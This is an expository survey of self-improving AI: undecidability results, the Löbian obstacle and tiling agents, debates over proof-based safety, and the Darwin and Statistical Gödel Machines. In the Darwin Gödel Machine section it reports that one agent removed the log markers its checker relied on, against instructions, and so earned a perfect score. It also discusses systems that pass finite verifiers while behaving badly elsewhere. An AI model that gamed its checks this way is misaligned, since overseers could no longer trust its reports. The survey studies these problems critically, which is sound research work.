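Moser and colleagues' theorems concern improvements, but Rice's theorem also applies to optimal changes under three conditions. The true objective must depend only on a program's behaviour, the agent must be free to choose any program, and some programs but not all must achieve the highest possible score. Optimality is then a property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack, so no general method can decide which programs are optimal. This conclusion is an inference from Rice's theorem, not a result in Moser and colleagues' paper.

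Rice's theorem doesn't apply if the agent can choose only from a finite list, because a table of right answers would count as a method even if nobody knew how to fill it in. The theorem also doesn't apply directly if speed matters, because two programs can give the same answers at different speeds.

There may be no highest score. If the objective is to print as large a number as possible, then for every program that prints a number, another prints a larger one. Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that some functions similarly have no fastest program. For any program that computes such a function, another computes it in at most half the time on all but finitely many inputs. A third program improves on the second in the same way, and so on without end. The speedup can also be far greater than twofold.

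An agent that had to compute one of these functions as fast as possible would have no ideal version of itself to find. But Blum constructed the functions to have this property, and they don't resemble most tasks people give computers. The faster program may also be faster only on inputs longer than any the agent will meet. And every program in the sequence gives the same answers, so an agent could keep speeding itself up without changing what it computes.

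For some tasks, by contrast, a short argument proves that a method is the best possible. Suppose an agent must sort five items of different weights with a balance that compares two at a time, using as few comparisons as possible in the worst case. Five items can be in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders. Each comparison has two possible results, so six comparisons can distinguish at most 2<sup>6</sup> = 64 orders. Every method therefore sometimes needs at least seven comparisons.

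A method that never needs more than seven works like this:

1. Compare two of the items, compare another two, and then compare the heavier items from the two pairs. Call the heaviest of the four *d*, its partner *c*, and the other pair *a* and *b*, with *b* the heavier. This takes three comparisons and shows that *a* < *b* < *d* and *c* < *d*.
2. Place the fifth item, *e*, among *a*, *b* and *d* by comparing it first with *b* and then with either *a* or *d*. This takes two comparisons.
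3. Place *c* among the items lighter than *d*. There are at most three of these (*a*, *b* and perhaps *e*), already in order, so two comparisons are enough.

An agent that adopted this method could be certain that no change to itself would reduce the number of comparisons further. It wouldn't have to examine other programs, because the count of 64 against 120 applies to every possible method. This is consistent with Rice's theorem, since the agent has proved something about one program it wrote rather than finding a way to judge all programs. The certainty covers only the number of comparisons, so a different method could still use less time or memory.

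### Yampolskiy on limits and convergence

Yampolskiy argues that self-improvement will run into limits. Physics limits how fast any computer can run, although he accepts that present machines are very far below that limit. Some problems, like checkers, leave no room for improvement once solved, and others can't be solved at any level of intelligence. He also argues that when a problem is too hard to solve exactly in a reasonable time, only more hardware will give better answers. That goes too far, because people do find approximate methods that give better answers on the same hardware.

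He also offers a short proof that deliberate self-improvement is impossible. Suppose a program can't solve some problem and then rewrites itself into a program that can. The rewriting was part of what the original program did, so the original could solve the problem after all, which is a contradiction. The proof works only if being able to solve a problem means solving it eventually, however long that takes. A rewrite that cuts the time from a million years to an hour would not count as an improvement, although designers want that sort of change.

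A result by Mahoney, which Yampolskiy reports, has a similar weakness. If each program produces the next without outside input, anyone with the first program and the number *n* can reproduce the *n*th. Writing down *n* takes only about log *n* bits, so later versions contain very little new information. But they could still be much faster, and an agent that learns from the world receives new information.

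Yampolskiy's "convergence theory" is a conjecture that systems trying to become superintelligent will all arrive at the same design. He reasons that if intelligence has an upper limit, different systems will reach it by different routes, then shorten their code to gain speed until they find the smallest program with that level of ability. He expects the result to resemble AIXI, a theoretical agent that makes perfectly rational decisions but would need infinite computing power. He says the conjecture would fail if intelligence has no limit, if several equally short programs reach the limit, or if systems specialise in different environments.

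The inference from speed to small size is doubtful, because a program that stores a table of answers can be longer and faster than one that computes them. Even if systems did converge, they might be unable to confirm it, because no general method can decide whether a program is the shortest with its behaviour.

### Self-certification and alignment

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) applies Rice's theorem to an agent's judgement of its own generality. Majumdar treats artificial general intelligence (AGI) as relative to a set of tasks, how often each occurs, a measure of performance and a budget of computing time and other resources. Majumdar concludes that no program can correctly certify, for every agent, whether it is general, and that self-improvement plans that rely on such certification are ill-posed.

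Insisting that a claim of generality specify the tasks is useful, but the proof has a gap. Rice's theorem is about all programs, including those that run forever, whereas Majumdar's agents must all stay within a budget. If there are finitely many tasks and the environment meets Moser and colleagues' assumptions, running an agent on every task gives its exact average score. If there are infinitely many tasks with known probabilities, a finite number of them can account for 99.9% of the total probability. If scores range from 0 to 1, simulating those tasks gives the average to within 0.001, so doubt remains only about agents very close to the required score.

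These calculations may require far more computation than the agent can perform, but that is a different obstacle from undecidability. The agent also needs good grounds for accepting only its next successor, which can be much easier to find than a method that judges every agent correctly.

Rice's theorem also applies to safety. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) use it to show that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary AI model meets a given standard of alignment. They conclude that designers should build systems from operations already proved to be aligned, and require every system to halt, instead of checking a finished model.

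In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) is more pessimistic and addresses goal preservation more directly. He represents self-modification as a computable rule that turns each program into its successor. For a broad class of these rules, he proves that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it and its successor are alike in being safe or unsafe. He describes this result as Rice's theorem applied one level up.

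He then claims that, under the same conditions, no algorithm can decide whether the successor of a program already known to be safe will also be safe. This doesn't follow, and one of his own examples refutes it. In that example, a program is safe if it answers every input, and the rule produces a successor that answers at most the input 0 and runs forever on all others. No successor is safe, so an algorithm that always outputs "unsafe" is right about every safe program. No algorithm can decide, however, whether the original program was safe.

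Some rules create the difficulty Gumbau Mezquita describes. Suppose a program is safe if it prints 1 on input 0, and the rule replaces it with a successor that prints 1 on input 0 only after the old program has finished working on input 1. An agent can know that the old program is safe and still have no general way to tell whether the successor is. But under a rule that leaves the response to input 0 unchanged and adds the answer to one more question at each step, a safe program stays safe forever while its abilities grow. Gumbau Mezquita's wider conclusion, that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting guarantee of safety, is therefore too strong.

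He also argues that the halting requirement proposed by Melo and colleagues doesn't solve the problem. He relies on Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can decide, for every statement in a standard logical language, whether it is true in all finite structures. He infers that nobody can certify safety across every possible finite hardware configuration. He accepts that exhaustive search could settle the question for any one configuration, though it might take impractically long. But designers need a guarantee for the machines they will actually use, and the theorem doesn't stop them from building a system from operations they have already proved safe.

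Another of his theorems concerns verifiers that check only a system's outputs on a finite set of inputs. A system can pass every check while behaving badly on all other inputs, even if the set changes over time, because the system can change with it. The theorem is correct, but it doesn't cover formal proofs or verifiers that read the system's code, where the instruction to behave differently outside the test set may be visible.

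Gumbau Mezquita argues that having a second AI supervise the first doesn't solve the problem, because a capable supervisor would also have to be a general, self-modifying AI that needs supervision. This assumes the supervisor has to work out for itself whether the first system is safe. If the first system has to supply a proof, the supervisor can be a much simpler program that checks proofs and never changes.

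## The view that stable goals require proof that successors can be trusted

An agent could use a fixed proof checker to prove that its goals will survive a rewrite, without also having to prove, as Schmidhuber's design requires, that the rewrite is its best option. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied such agents in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, a draft that MIRI published in 2013. They wanted a design that "tiles", or repeats from one agent to the next. They found that an agent with the most straightforward proof-based design can't approve even an exact copy of itself.

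### Small risks over many changes

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the post that announced the paper, explained why he was interested in proof. He didn't expect it to provide absolute safety. He wanted to avoid a separate risk of catastrophe at every self-modification, because such risks accumulate. If each change has an independent probability *r* of ruining the agent's goals, the chance that the goals survive *n* changes is

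(1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If each change carries a one-in-a-million risk of failure, the chance of no failure is about 37% after a million changes and about one in 22,000 after ten million. For a 99% chance of making a billion changes without a failure, the risk per change must be no more than about one in a hundred billion.

Proofs don't add a separate risk at each step if their axioms are true. If there is a 1% chance that one of the axioms is false, there is a 99% chance that every proof is reliable, whether the agent makes ten changes or ten billion. But one false axiom could undermine all the proofs at once. Yudkowsky expected early self-modification to happen inside a computer chip, which is predictable enough for axioms to describe well. A chip can still make an error while checking a proof, but repeating the check can make that risk very small.

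The 37% figure assumes that the risk per change stays the same. If the agent got better at checking, halving the risk with each change, the total risk would stay below two in a million however many changes it made. Many changes may also have no effect on the agent's goals. If only a thousand of the million could damage them, the chance that the goals survive would be 99.9%. Yudkowsky suggested requiring proof only for certain kinds of change, such as those to code that affects how the agent represents or interprets its goals, and only during some stages of its development.

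### Löb's theorem

Let *T* be a formal system, made up of axioms and rules of inference, that is strong enough for arithmetic. *T* can express statements about its own proofs, because a proof is a string of symbols and a number can encode any string. Let Prov(φ) be the statement that *T* proves φ. Anyone who trusts *T* believes that if *T* proves φ, then φ is true, which in symbols is Prov(φ) → φ. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that *T* can prove this only when it adds nothing:

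If *T* proves Prov(φ) → φ, then *T* proves φ.

The theorem follows from another of Gödel's results, that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency:

1. Suppose *T* proves Prov(φ) → φ.
2. Make a new system, *T*′, by adding to *T* the axiom that φ is false. *T*′ proves that *T* doesn't prove φ, since φ would otherwise be true.
3. If *T* doesn't prove φ, then adding the axiom that φ is false can't cause a contradiction. *T*′ can follow this reasoning, so it proves that *T*′ is consistent.
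4. By Gödel's result, *T*′ must then be inconsistent.
5. The assumption that φ is false therefore contradicts the axioms of *T*, which means that *T* proves φ.

So *T* can assert a particular statement once it has proved that statement, but it can't prove in advance the general principle that whatever it proves is true.

### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose an agent, *A*, manages a dam, and its goal *G* is that the water never overflows the wall. *A* takes an action *b* only if it has a proof in the system *T* that *b* → *G*, meaning that the water will not overflow if *A* takes that action. *A* is now considering handing control of the dam to a faster successor, *B*, which has the same goal, follows the same rule and also uses *T*.

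1. Handing over to *B* is an action, so *A* needs a proof in *T* that the water won't overflow if *B* takes over.
2. *A* can't work out everything *B* will do, because *B* will think faster and will meet situations that *A* hasn't considered. *A* therefore needs a general argument about how *B* makes decisions. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this requirement the Vingean principle, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge.
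3. *A* can read *B*'s code and prove that *B* will take an action *b* only if *T* proves *b* → *G*.
4. To conclude that *B*'s actions will be safe, *A* also needs *T* to prove, for every action *b* open to *B*, that Prov(*b* → *G*) → (*b* → *G*).
5. By Löb's theorem, *T* can prove this only for actions that it can already prove safe. One of the actions open to *B* is to block the spillway during a flood. If the axioms of *T* are true, *T* can't prove that this is safe.
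6. *A* therefore can't complete the argument, so it refuses to hand over to *B*.

*A* might instead try to prove that *B* will never block the spillway. If the only thing stopping *B* is the lack of a proof that blocking it is safe, *A* would have to prove that *T* contains no such proof. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so *A* would in effect be proving that *T* is consistent, which Gödel's result rules out.

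The same reasoning prevents *A* from approving even an exact copy of itself, the most harmless successor anyone could offer it. The Löbian obstacle therefore differs from the limits that Moser and colleagues describe, where the gate fails on a candidate constructed to defeat it but may work well on others.

*A* could still require *B* to submit each proof for checking before acting. *A* would then need no general principle about what *T* proves. Checking a proof is usually much faster than finding one, so *B* could still be useful. But *A* would have to keep supervising *B* and could never hand over control completely.

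### Attempts to avoid the obstacle

A stronger system can prove that a weaker one is reliable. Let *T*<sub>0</sub> be an ordinary system, and let *T*<sub>1</sub> be *T*<sub>0</sub> with extra axioms stating that whatever *T*<sub>0</sub> proves is true. *T*<sub>2</sub> adds the same kind of axioms about *T*<sub>1</sub>, and so on. An agent that uses *T*<sub>10</sub> can approve a successor that uses *T*<sub>9</sub>, which can approve one that uses *T*<sub>8</sub>. After ten replacements, the agent uses *T*<sub>0</sub> and can't approve another successor of this kind. Designers can delay this by starting with *T*<sub>1,000,000</sub>, but each successor will still be able to prove less than the one before it, even though the process is meant to improve the agent.

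Benja Fallenstein, who worked with MIRI, proposed a method called parametric polymorphism that avoids this countdown. In one version, the formal system has a symbol, κ, for an unspecified whole number. Its extra axioms state that if κ is greater than 0 and the system proves a statement about κ, the same statement is true of κ − 1. Löb's theorem doesn't block this, because the axioms assert only a slightly weaker version of what the system proves. The axioms are also safe to add. They have no effect when κ is 0, so everything the system proves is true when κ is 0. This makes the axioms true when κ is 1, which makes them true when κ is 2, and so on.

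The dam's manager could use this system to prove that each of its actions will prevent an overflow for the next κ steps. A successor with the same rule will choose actions that provably do the same. The extra axioms let the manager conclude that the successor will prevent an overflow for κ − 1 steps after taking over. Adding the one step needed for the handover gives κ steps, so the manager can approve the successor. The successor can approve its own successor in the same way, and no proof system in the series is weaker than the one before it.

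This works well when the goal is to prevent something, since the guarantee covers any finite number of steps, but less well when the goal is to achieve something. An agent that has to repair the dam at some point can't prove that the repair will happen within κ steps, because κ might be 0. The agent would need a deadline or some other change to its goal.

Full self-trust would cause a different problem. Suppose an agent must eventually press a button, but may wait until tomorrow if it can prove that its successor, which follows the same rule, will make sure the button gets pressed. An agent that fully trusted its successor's proofs could reason that the successor will either press the button or have a proof that a later successor will press it. Either way, someone will press the button, so the agent waits. Every successor reasons in the same way, so no one ever presses the button. Yudkowsky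 called this the procrastination paradox. A good solution to the Löbian obstacle must let the agent trust its successors without allowing this argument.

Agents can also reason with probabilities instead of proofs. According to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. He didn't show that any probabilistic agent tiles. That year, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz found a consistent way for an agent to assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. If the agent's probability for φ lies strictly between *a* and *b*, the agent is certain that it does. The agent can therefore know its own probabilities to any accuracy, but not exactly.

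That small inaccuracy prevents a contradiction. Let φ be the statement "the agent's probability for φ is less than ½". If the probability were less than ½, the agent would be certain of this, and so certain of φ, which would make the probability 1. If it were more than ½, the agent would be certain that φ is false, which would make the probability 0. The probability must therefore be exactly ½, and the agent must remain unsure whether it is slightly less. However, no program can calculate such probabilities for all statements. Demski and colleagues expect that working within this framework would improve their own results but leave those results somewhat unrealistic.

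Later research at MIRI used reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that answer questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle themselves. An agent with such an oracle can reason about agents like itself without contradiction, but only because it can look ahead to the result of any computation. The oracle therefore doesn't help explain how an agent could trust a successor whose decisions it can't predict.

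Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and colleagues made more progress on that question with *Logical Induction* (2016). A logical inductor is a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes more. It treats the probabilities as market prices and sets them so that no trader using a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. This gives the inductor a form of self-trust. Its present probability for a statement, conditional on its later probability being above 90%, is at least about 90%.

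This is close to what the dam's manager lacked, and a program can in principle run it. But the guarantee holds only in the long run. Demski and colleagues point out that an inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. An agent that relied on them for an irreversible change could ruin its goals long before its beliefs became reliable.

### Whether the obstacle stops a Gödel machine

Steunebrink was right to see Löb's theorem as a possible difficulty for a Gödel machine. The theorem blocks the most natural argument for replacing the machine's proof searcher, though it doesn't make replacement impossible.

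Suppose the machine considers a new searcher that uses the same axioms, *A*, and makes a rewrite only after proving the target theorem. Schmidhuber can conclude that any rewrite it makes will be worthwhile, because he assumes that what *A* proves is true. The machine has to reach this conclusion within *A*, and *A* can't prove that all its own theorems are true. So the machine may be unable to use the reasoning that leads its designers to trust it.

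The machine can still replace the searcher with a program whose rewards it can calculate directly, such as one that only presses a lever, because this requires no trust in future proofs. Switching to a searcher that produces the same proofs twice as fast is harder to justify. The machine can prove that the same rewrites will come sooner, but to prefer this it must also have grounds for expecting those rewrites to be good.

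Schmidhuber's reply to Rice's theorem, that a machine with a limited life will meet only finitely many events, also applies here in principle. In a limited time, the new searcher can write only proofs up to some maximum length. The present machine could generate every proof up to that length and so confirm that it had already proved every conclusion the new searcher could reach. But this would take far too long, and a machine that had done it would not need the new searcher.

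Designers could also add an axiom that everything *A* proves is true. The machine could then trust a searcher that used only the old axioms, but not one that also used the new axiom. This starts the same countdown from stronger to weaker systems.

Yudkowsky also objects that Schmidhuber's criterion for switching programs is "underspecified". He considers the obvious alternatives inadequate for an agent with limited computing power. Such an agent can't insist on the best possible action because it can't find it. If it accepts any successor that is good enough, it may approve one much worse than it could have built. His paper with Herreshoff left open both this problem and the question of how an agent that maximises expected utility should approve its successors.

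### The debate over demanding proof

The 2013 paper led to long online debates about whether an agent needs proof. Some critics objected that requiring proof restricts the search for improvements too much. A chess player who has proved there is no checkmate in three moves may still miss a checkmate in four that a less rigorous search might have found. One critic argued that proof-based optimisation keeps an agent from harming itself but, like fighting with both hands tied, isn't much help against an opponent.

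This objection is strong if every change needs a proof, but weaker against Yudkowsky's proposal, because he wanted proof only where a mistake could be catastrophic. An agent could use ordinary testing for a new image recogniser and require proof only for changes to the code that interprets its goals. But the two are hard to separate. If the goals refer to people, for example, a new image recogniser may also change what the agent treats as a person.

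Critics with experience of program verification argued that the agent can choose changes that are easy to check. Suppose a robot arm must never press a certain button. The agent can divide the arm's possible positions into a few hundred zones and, for each new program, list every move between zones that the program might cause, including any it can't rule out. A simple search then shows whether any sequence of these moves could reach the button. The method rejects some safe programs, but it never accepts a dangerous one if the list includes every possible move. On this view, the Löbian obstacle affects only a naive strategy, in which the agent tries to justify a successor on the grounds that the successor will also use proofs.

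Defenders of MIRI's work replied that this strategy becomes necessary after many generations. People can examine the first version in detail but not the millionth, which its predecessor will have designed using principles they don't understand. They would have to reason that each version builds only safe successors, so the last one is safe. The first version can't predict the millionth's design either, so it needs the same kind of reasoning. Critics who say that an agent is safe if it accepts only provably safe changes rely on this reasoning too.

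The reply shows why checking the next successor in detail isn't enough if that successor can later change its own rules for accepting changes. It is less convincing if part of the agent stays the same. One critic described a robot whose safety module could veto any dangerous action, and asked whether the module would block the robot from replacing one sorting method with a faster one. The robot could prove that both methods give the same results and that the module is unchanged. It would need to prove only that the change doesn't affect what the module approves, not that everything the module approves is safe. This kind of proof may cover many useful changes, but it doesn't cover changes to the module itself.

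Other critics thought that careful reasoning without formal proof might be enough. People plan their own future decisions without running into Löb's theorem, so an AI might do the same. A defender asked one of these critics to imagine a copy of his own brain running on a computer and making itself much more intelligent through billions of small changes. The defender expected the copy either to end up with very different values, or to realise how much confidence each change required and stop long before the billionth. He thought ordinary human reasoning couldn't provide enough confidence for most of the changes, and formal proof was the only method he knew that could.

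The arithmetic supports the defender if the risks are independent and the changes number in the billions. The critic accepted that human reasoning might not be safe enough, but thought that some other method, closer to human reasoning than to formal logic, probably would be. The defender considered this possible but unlikely. Neither could produce such a method or point to a working system that had run into the obstacle. The defender said he could describe simple logical agents that failed because of it, but not a realistic one, since nobody knew how to write a general AI.

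A commenter on Yudkowsky's announcement asked why this model of self-improvement should be more relevant than many others. A chess program that adjusts its own evaluation of positions also improves itself, and in a sense so does the Chinese economy. If there are ten billion equally plausible models, the commenter argued, work on one of them is unlikely to matter. Yudkowsky answered that researchers have to start with some exact model to discover what it fails to explain. He compared his problem to chess with unlimited computing power. Knowing how to play perfectly under those conditions is very far from building a chess computer, he said, but someone who can't explain even the unlimited case is confused about chess.

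The comparison is reasonable as a defence of early theoretical research. It doesn't show that an agent must use proofs to keep its goals, and Yudkowsky admitted that he couldn't be certain the analogy held. Logical proofs are also convenient because a new fact never invalidates a valid one, so one part of an agent can suggest an action by any method while another part checks the proof. With probabilistic reasoning, a new fact can change whether an action is worth taking, so an agent that accepts an action because someone has presented favourable evidence may be overlooking evidence that nobody presented. Yudkowsky gave this as the reason his division between suggesting and checking doesn't work for agents that maximise expected utility.

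### Tiling without proof

Abram Demski has continued to work on tiling but has lost interest in the Löbian approach. He thinks results about probabilistic agents can be strong enough and depend on less suspicious-looking solutions. He also thinks it is better to prove that a whole system has and keeps certain safety properties than to require the system to prove that each of its actions is safe. He still expects reasoning like Löb's to matter for cooperation between agents.

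Demski and colleagues say that one agent trusts another if it doesn't prefer to modify the other when given the opportunity. An agent tiles if its earlier versions trust its later ones in this sense. The definition always depends on which modifications are possible.

Their theorems concern updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. A UDT agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before learning its situation. In a standard example, a perfect predictor flips a fair coin. On heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. On tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid the $10 on heads. Before the flip, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average (half of $100 minus half of $10). After seeing heads, an ordinary agent will refuse, because paying can only lose money. If it could modify itself before the flip, it would therefore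 want to become an agent that pays. A UDT agent pays anyway, so it gains nothing by modifying itself.

In the first theorem, the agent chooses its whole policy at once, meaning what it will do in every possible situation. The theorem assumes that the world is fair, so rewards depend only on how the agent behaves and not on how it makes decisions. For every policy that includes a self-modification, there is then another that produces the same outward behaviour without one. For example, instead of rewiring itself with a soldering iron, a robot could pretend to do so and then act as the rewired robot would have. The two policies earn the same reward, so the agent never strictly prefers the self-modification.

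The proof is easy because the agent has decided everything in advance. Real agents have to think again as new situations arise, so Demski and colleagues turn to an earlier version of UDT that chooses one action at a time. This agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it chooses between a red and a green button twice, with no memory of its first choice, and earns $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects to choose red the other time, it will choose red this time. It would do better if it could modify itself to choose green both times. The second theorem assumes that such problems don't occur. Demski and colleagues are dissatisfied with it because the agent's trust in itself then depends entirely on an assumption that its decisions are good.

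Their third theorem comes closest to the original aim. Suppose a robot makes one decision in the morning and another in the afternoon. In the morning, it can rewire itself so that it will recharge in the afternoon whatever happens. The proof shows in five steps that this is no better than leaving the afternoon decision open:

1. Rewiring itself is worth exactly as much as pretending to rewire itself and then recharging in the afternoon anyway. This is another fairness assumption.
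2. That pair of actions can't be worth more than the best pair available, as long as the morning action in the best pair isn't a self-modification.
3. The robot expects to do at least as well if it leaves the afternoon action to a calculation that picks out the best pair, even though it doesn't know what the answer will be. Demski and colleagues call this assumption "Faith in Joint Argmax".
4. The robot is certain that this calculation will give the same answer as choosing the best afternoon action separately. This assumption rules out the problem with the two buttons.
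5. The robot knows that it will in fact choose its afternoon action in that way. So some ordinary action in the morning is at least as good as rewiring itself.

The robot only needs to know how it will decide what to do in the afternoon, not what it will do. It can therefore trust a decision that it can't predict, and the argument doesn't require a formal system to prove its own reliability.

The assumptions are still very strong. Each self-modification can set the agent's behaviour in only one situation, and it can't force another self-modification. Rewriting a goal would usually change what the agent does in many situations, so the third theorem doesn't cover it. The third step requires the agent to know how good its future choice will be before it knows what the choice is, which Demski and colleagues compare to knowing the value of your next chess move without knowing the move. The theorem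 also shows only that the agent doesn't strictly prefer to change itself, so it might still make a change that is exactly as good as no change.

The newer model also doesn't cover the 2013 problem, in which the dam's manager wanted to hand over to a faster successor and couldn't justify it. In the newer model, a self-modification only settles how the agent will act in some situation, so making the agent faster or more knowledgeable doesn't count as one. The theorems give conditions under which an agent has no reason to abandon its way of deciding, but they don't show how it could recognise a more capable successor that shares its goals.

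Demski and colleagues want to extend the results to agents that haven't had time to work out all the consequences of what they know. Logical inductors are a natural starting point, but they don't combine easily with UDT. A UDT agent follows the commitments that its earliest beliefs would have favoured, and an inductor's earliest beliefs are close to arbitrary. The agent would need a way to use what it has since worked out without giving up the commitments that make it stable. Demski and colleagues suggest conditions that might achieve this but haven't proved a theorem from them.

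An anonymous manuscript written after September 2025, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, tries to weaken the assumption in the third step. It allows the agent to misjudge the value of its future choice by some amount, ε. The other steps in the original proof are exact, so they don't increase the error, and a self-modification can look better than the best ordinary action by at most ε. The manuscript then considers an agent that repeatedly faces the same decisions and learns from the results. Under further conditions, the agent's average error falls to zero.

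One of the manuscript's results requires the agent to keep trying every combination of ordinary actions, though less and less often. Under the fairness assumption, each self-modification is worth the same as some combination of ordinary actions, so the agent can learn what a self-modification is worth without irreversibly changing itself.

The manuscript shows no sign of peer review, and it keeps the restriction that a self-modification can affect only one situation. Even if the proofs are correct, an average error of zero in the long run is a weak guarantee against catastrophe. An agent that made a serious mistake on its 10th decision, its 100th, its 1,000th and so on would meet this standard, because its mistakes would keep getting rarer even though they never stopped. If one of them led it to replace its goals, it might have no later chance to correct the error.

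## The view that statistical testing can replace proof

A tool that runs tests seems likely to help a coding agent, but this is hard to prove, because a tool designed for one set-up may confuse an agent that works in another. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Darwin Gödel Machine* to explain why they gave up on proof. It is easy, though, to add the tool and count how many tasks the agent then solves. On this view, a self-improving system needs the kind of evidence that doctors want before they prescribe a new drug. It can accept a few bad changes as long as it limits how many. The impossibility theorems do not rule this out, because they concern gates that must be right about every program.

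### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of coding agents, which starts with a single member. Each agent consists of Python code around a frozen language model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the main experiment. The first agent has only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The system then repeats these steps:

1. It picks a parent from the archive at random, favouring agents that score well and agents with few offspring. Every agent has some chance.
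2. The parent studies the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its own code.
3. The system tries the new agent on ten programming tasks. If the agent runs and can still edit code, it enters the archive and attempts 50 more.
4. An agent that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks in the archive's top two attempts another 140.

The archive keeps every agent that still works, even one that scores below its parent. This helps the system avoid getting stuck the way greedy agents do. The best agent in the main experiment had two ancestors that scored lower than their parents.

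After 80 rounds over about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems in open-source Python projects, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. A score near 50% on 200 tasks has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so luck can't explain a gain of 30 points. Luck could easily explain a small difference between two agents in the archive, because a score from 60 tasks has a standard error of about 6.5 points.

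The improvements also carried over to a different language model and to different benchmarks. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the language model with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the best agent solved 59.5%. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original score. The agent developed on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, up only slightly from the original 20.0%. Self-modification seems to have mattered, since progress soon slowed when the first agent did all the rewriting.

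SWE-bench has since turned out to be a poor measure. Zhang and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified, a subset of tasks that people had checked were solvable. OpenAI audited it in February 2026 and found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and the tests for at least 59.4% of them rejected correct solutions. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026. Exposure to the problems in training can't easily explain why one agent beats another that uses the same model. But an agent could gain points by learning to pass faulty tests without getting better at fixing software.

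In a smaller experiment, an agent earned a higher score without solving the problem. Language models sometimes claim to have used a tool when they haven't, and Zhang and colleagues tried to get the system to correct this. They scored agents with a checker that relied on special markers in the agents' logs. Agent 114 in the archive removed the markers, although its instructions prohibited this. The checker could then no longer detect false claims, so it reported none and gave the agent a perfect score.

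The procedure for choosing parents and maintaining the archive stayed fixed in this system. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) cites a later system, Hyperagents, that can edit its own procedure for making modifications. Another successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, rates an agent partly by its clade, a biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes this as an approximation to the Gödel machine. The comparison is fair in one respect, because the value of a rewrite in Schmidhuber's target theorem also depends on everything that follows from it. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, however, has to estimate this value from results.

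### The Statistical Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine sets no limit on how often its tests can be wrong. Wu and colleagues add such a limit in the Statistical Gödel Machine. The agent can use any data to develop a candidate. The system then freezes the candidate, compares it with the current agent on newly drawn tasks, and adopts it only if it passes a statistical test called an improvement certificate. A candidate no better than the current agent has at most a probability α of passing.

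An error budget for the whole run determines α. Suppose the designers want at most a 5% chance that the system will ever accept a change that isn't an improvement. One suitable rule allows the *k*th test an error probability of

α<sub>*k*</sub> = 0.05 / (*k*(*k* + 1))

The first test then gets 2.5%, the second about 0.83% and the third about 0.42%. These allowances add up to 5% even over infinitely many tests, because 1/(*k*(*k* + 1)) equals 1/*k* − 1/(*k* + 1), so everything after the first 1 cancels in the sum. The chance of at least one mistake can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, so it stays below 5% however long the system runs. Shrinking the permitted risk with each test therefore answers Yudkowsky's worry about accumulating risks, at least for mistakes about the score.

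Smaller error probabilities require more evidence. For one standard test, Wu and colleagues' formula gives a number of comparisons, *n*, that is enough for a 90% chance of accepting a true improvement of size μ:

*n* > (2/μ²) (√ln(1/α) + √ln 10)²

If a candidate's success rate on tasks is 5 percentage points higher than the current agent's, then μ is 0.05. About 9,500 comparisons are enough if the candidate is the first the system tests, 14,700 if it is the tenth and 20,100 if it is the hundredth. The number of comparisons needed therefore grows slowly as the system tests more candidates, but much faster as improvements get smaller. A gain of one point needs 25 times as many comparisons as a gain of five.

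The system may also stop improving because later candidate changes would need stronger evidence than a test can supply. Wu and colleagues prove that the system will almost certainly accept only finitely many changes if the evidence from any one test can't exceed a fixed strength and the error allowances have a finite sum.

Wu and colleagues simulated 2,000 runs of a program for estimating integrals that repeatedly adjusted how finely it divided each problem over 40 rounds. When the program adopted every change that did better on eight quick comparisons, 76.5% of the runs accepted at least one change that wasn't an improvement. With certificates, no run accepted such a change, and the average final success rate rose from 75.82% to 77.66%, but the program needed 8.9 times as many comparisons. A constant 5% error limit on each test also prevented every mistake and used slightly fewer comparisons,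 so the result supports careful testing more than the shrinking allowance. When the researchers required more accurate estimates, even the quick comparisons led to no mistakes, and the certificates only added comparisons.

They also trained an image classifier. In the first round, three copies continued training at different learning rates, and the system compared the most promising copy with its parent on 25,000 images drawn from a fixed pool. Only the copy was right on 3,941 of them, and only the parent was right on 954, so the system adopted the copy. In the second round, the new candidate scored 0.43 points higher than its parent during development. But on the confirmation images, only the candidate was right 401 times and only its parent was right 405 times, so the system rejected it. The adopted version scored 77.35% on a final set of images, compared with 65.36% for the original. This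 shows that the procedure can be used to train a real model, but two decisions are too few to show how often it makes mistakes.

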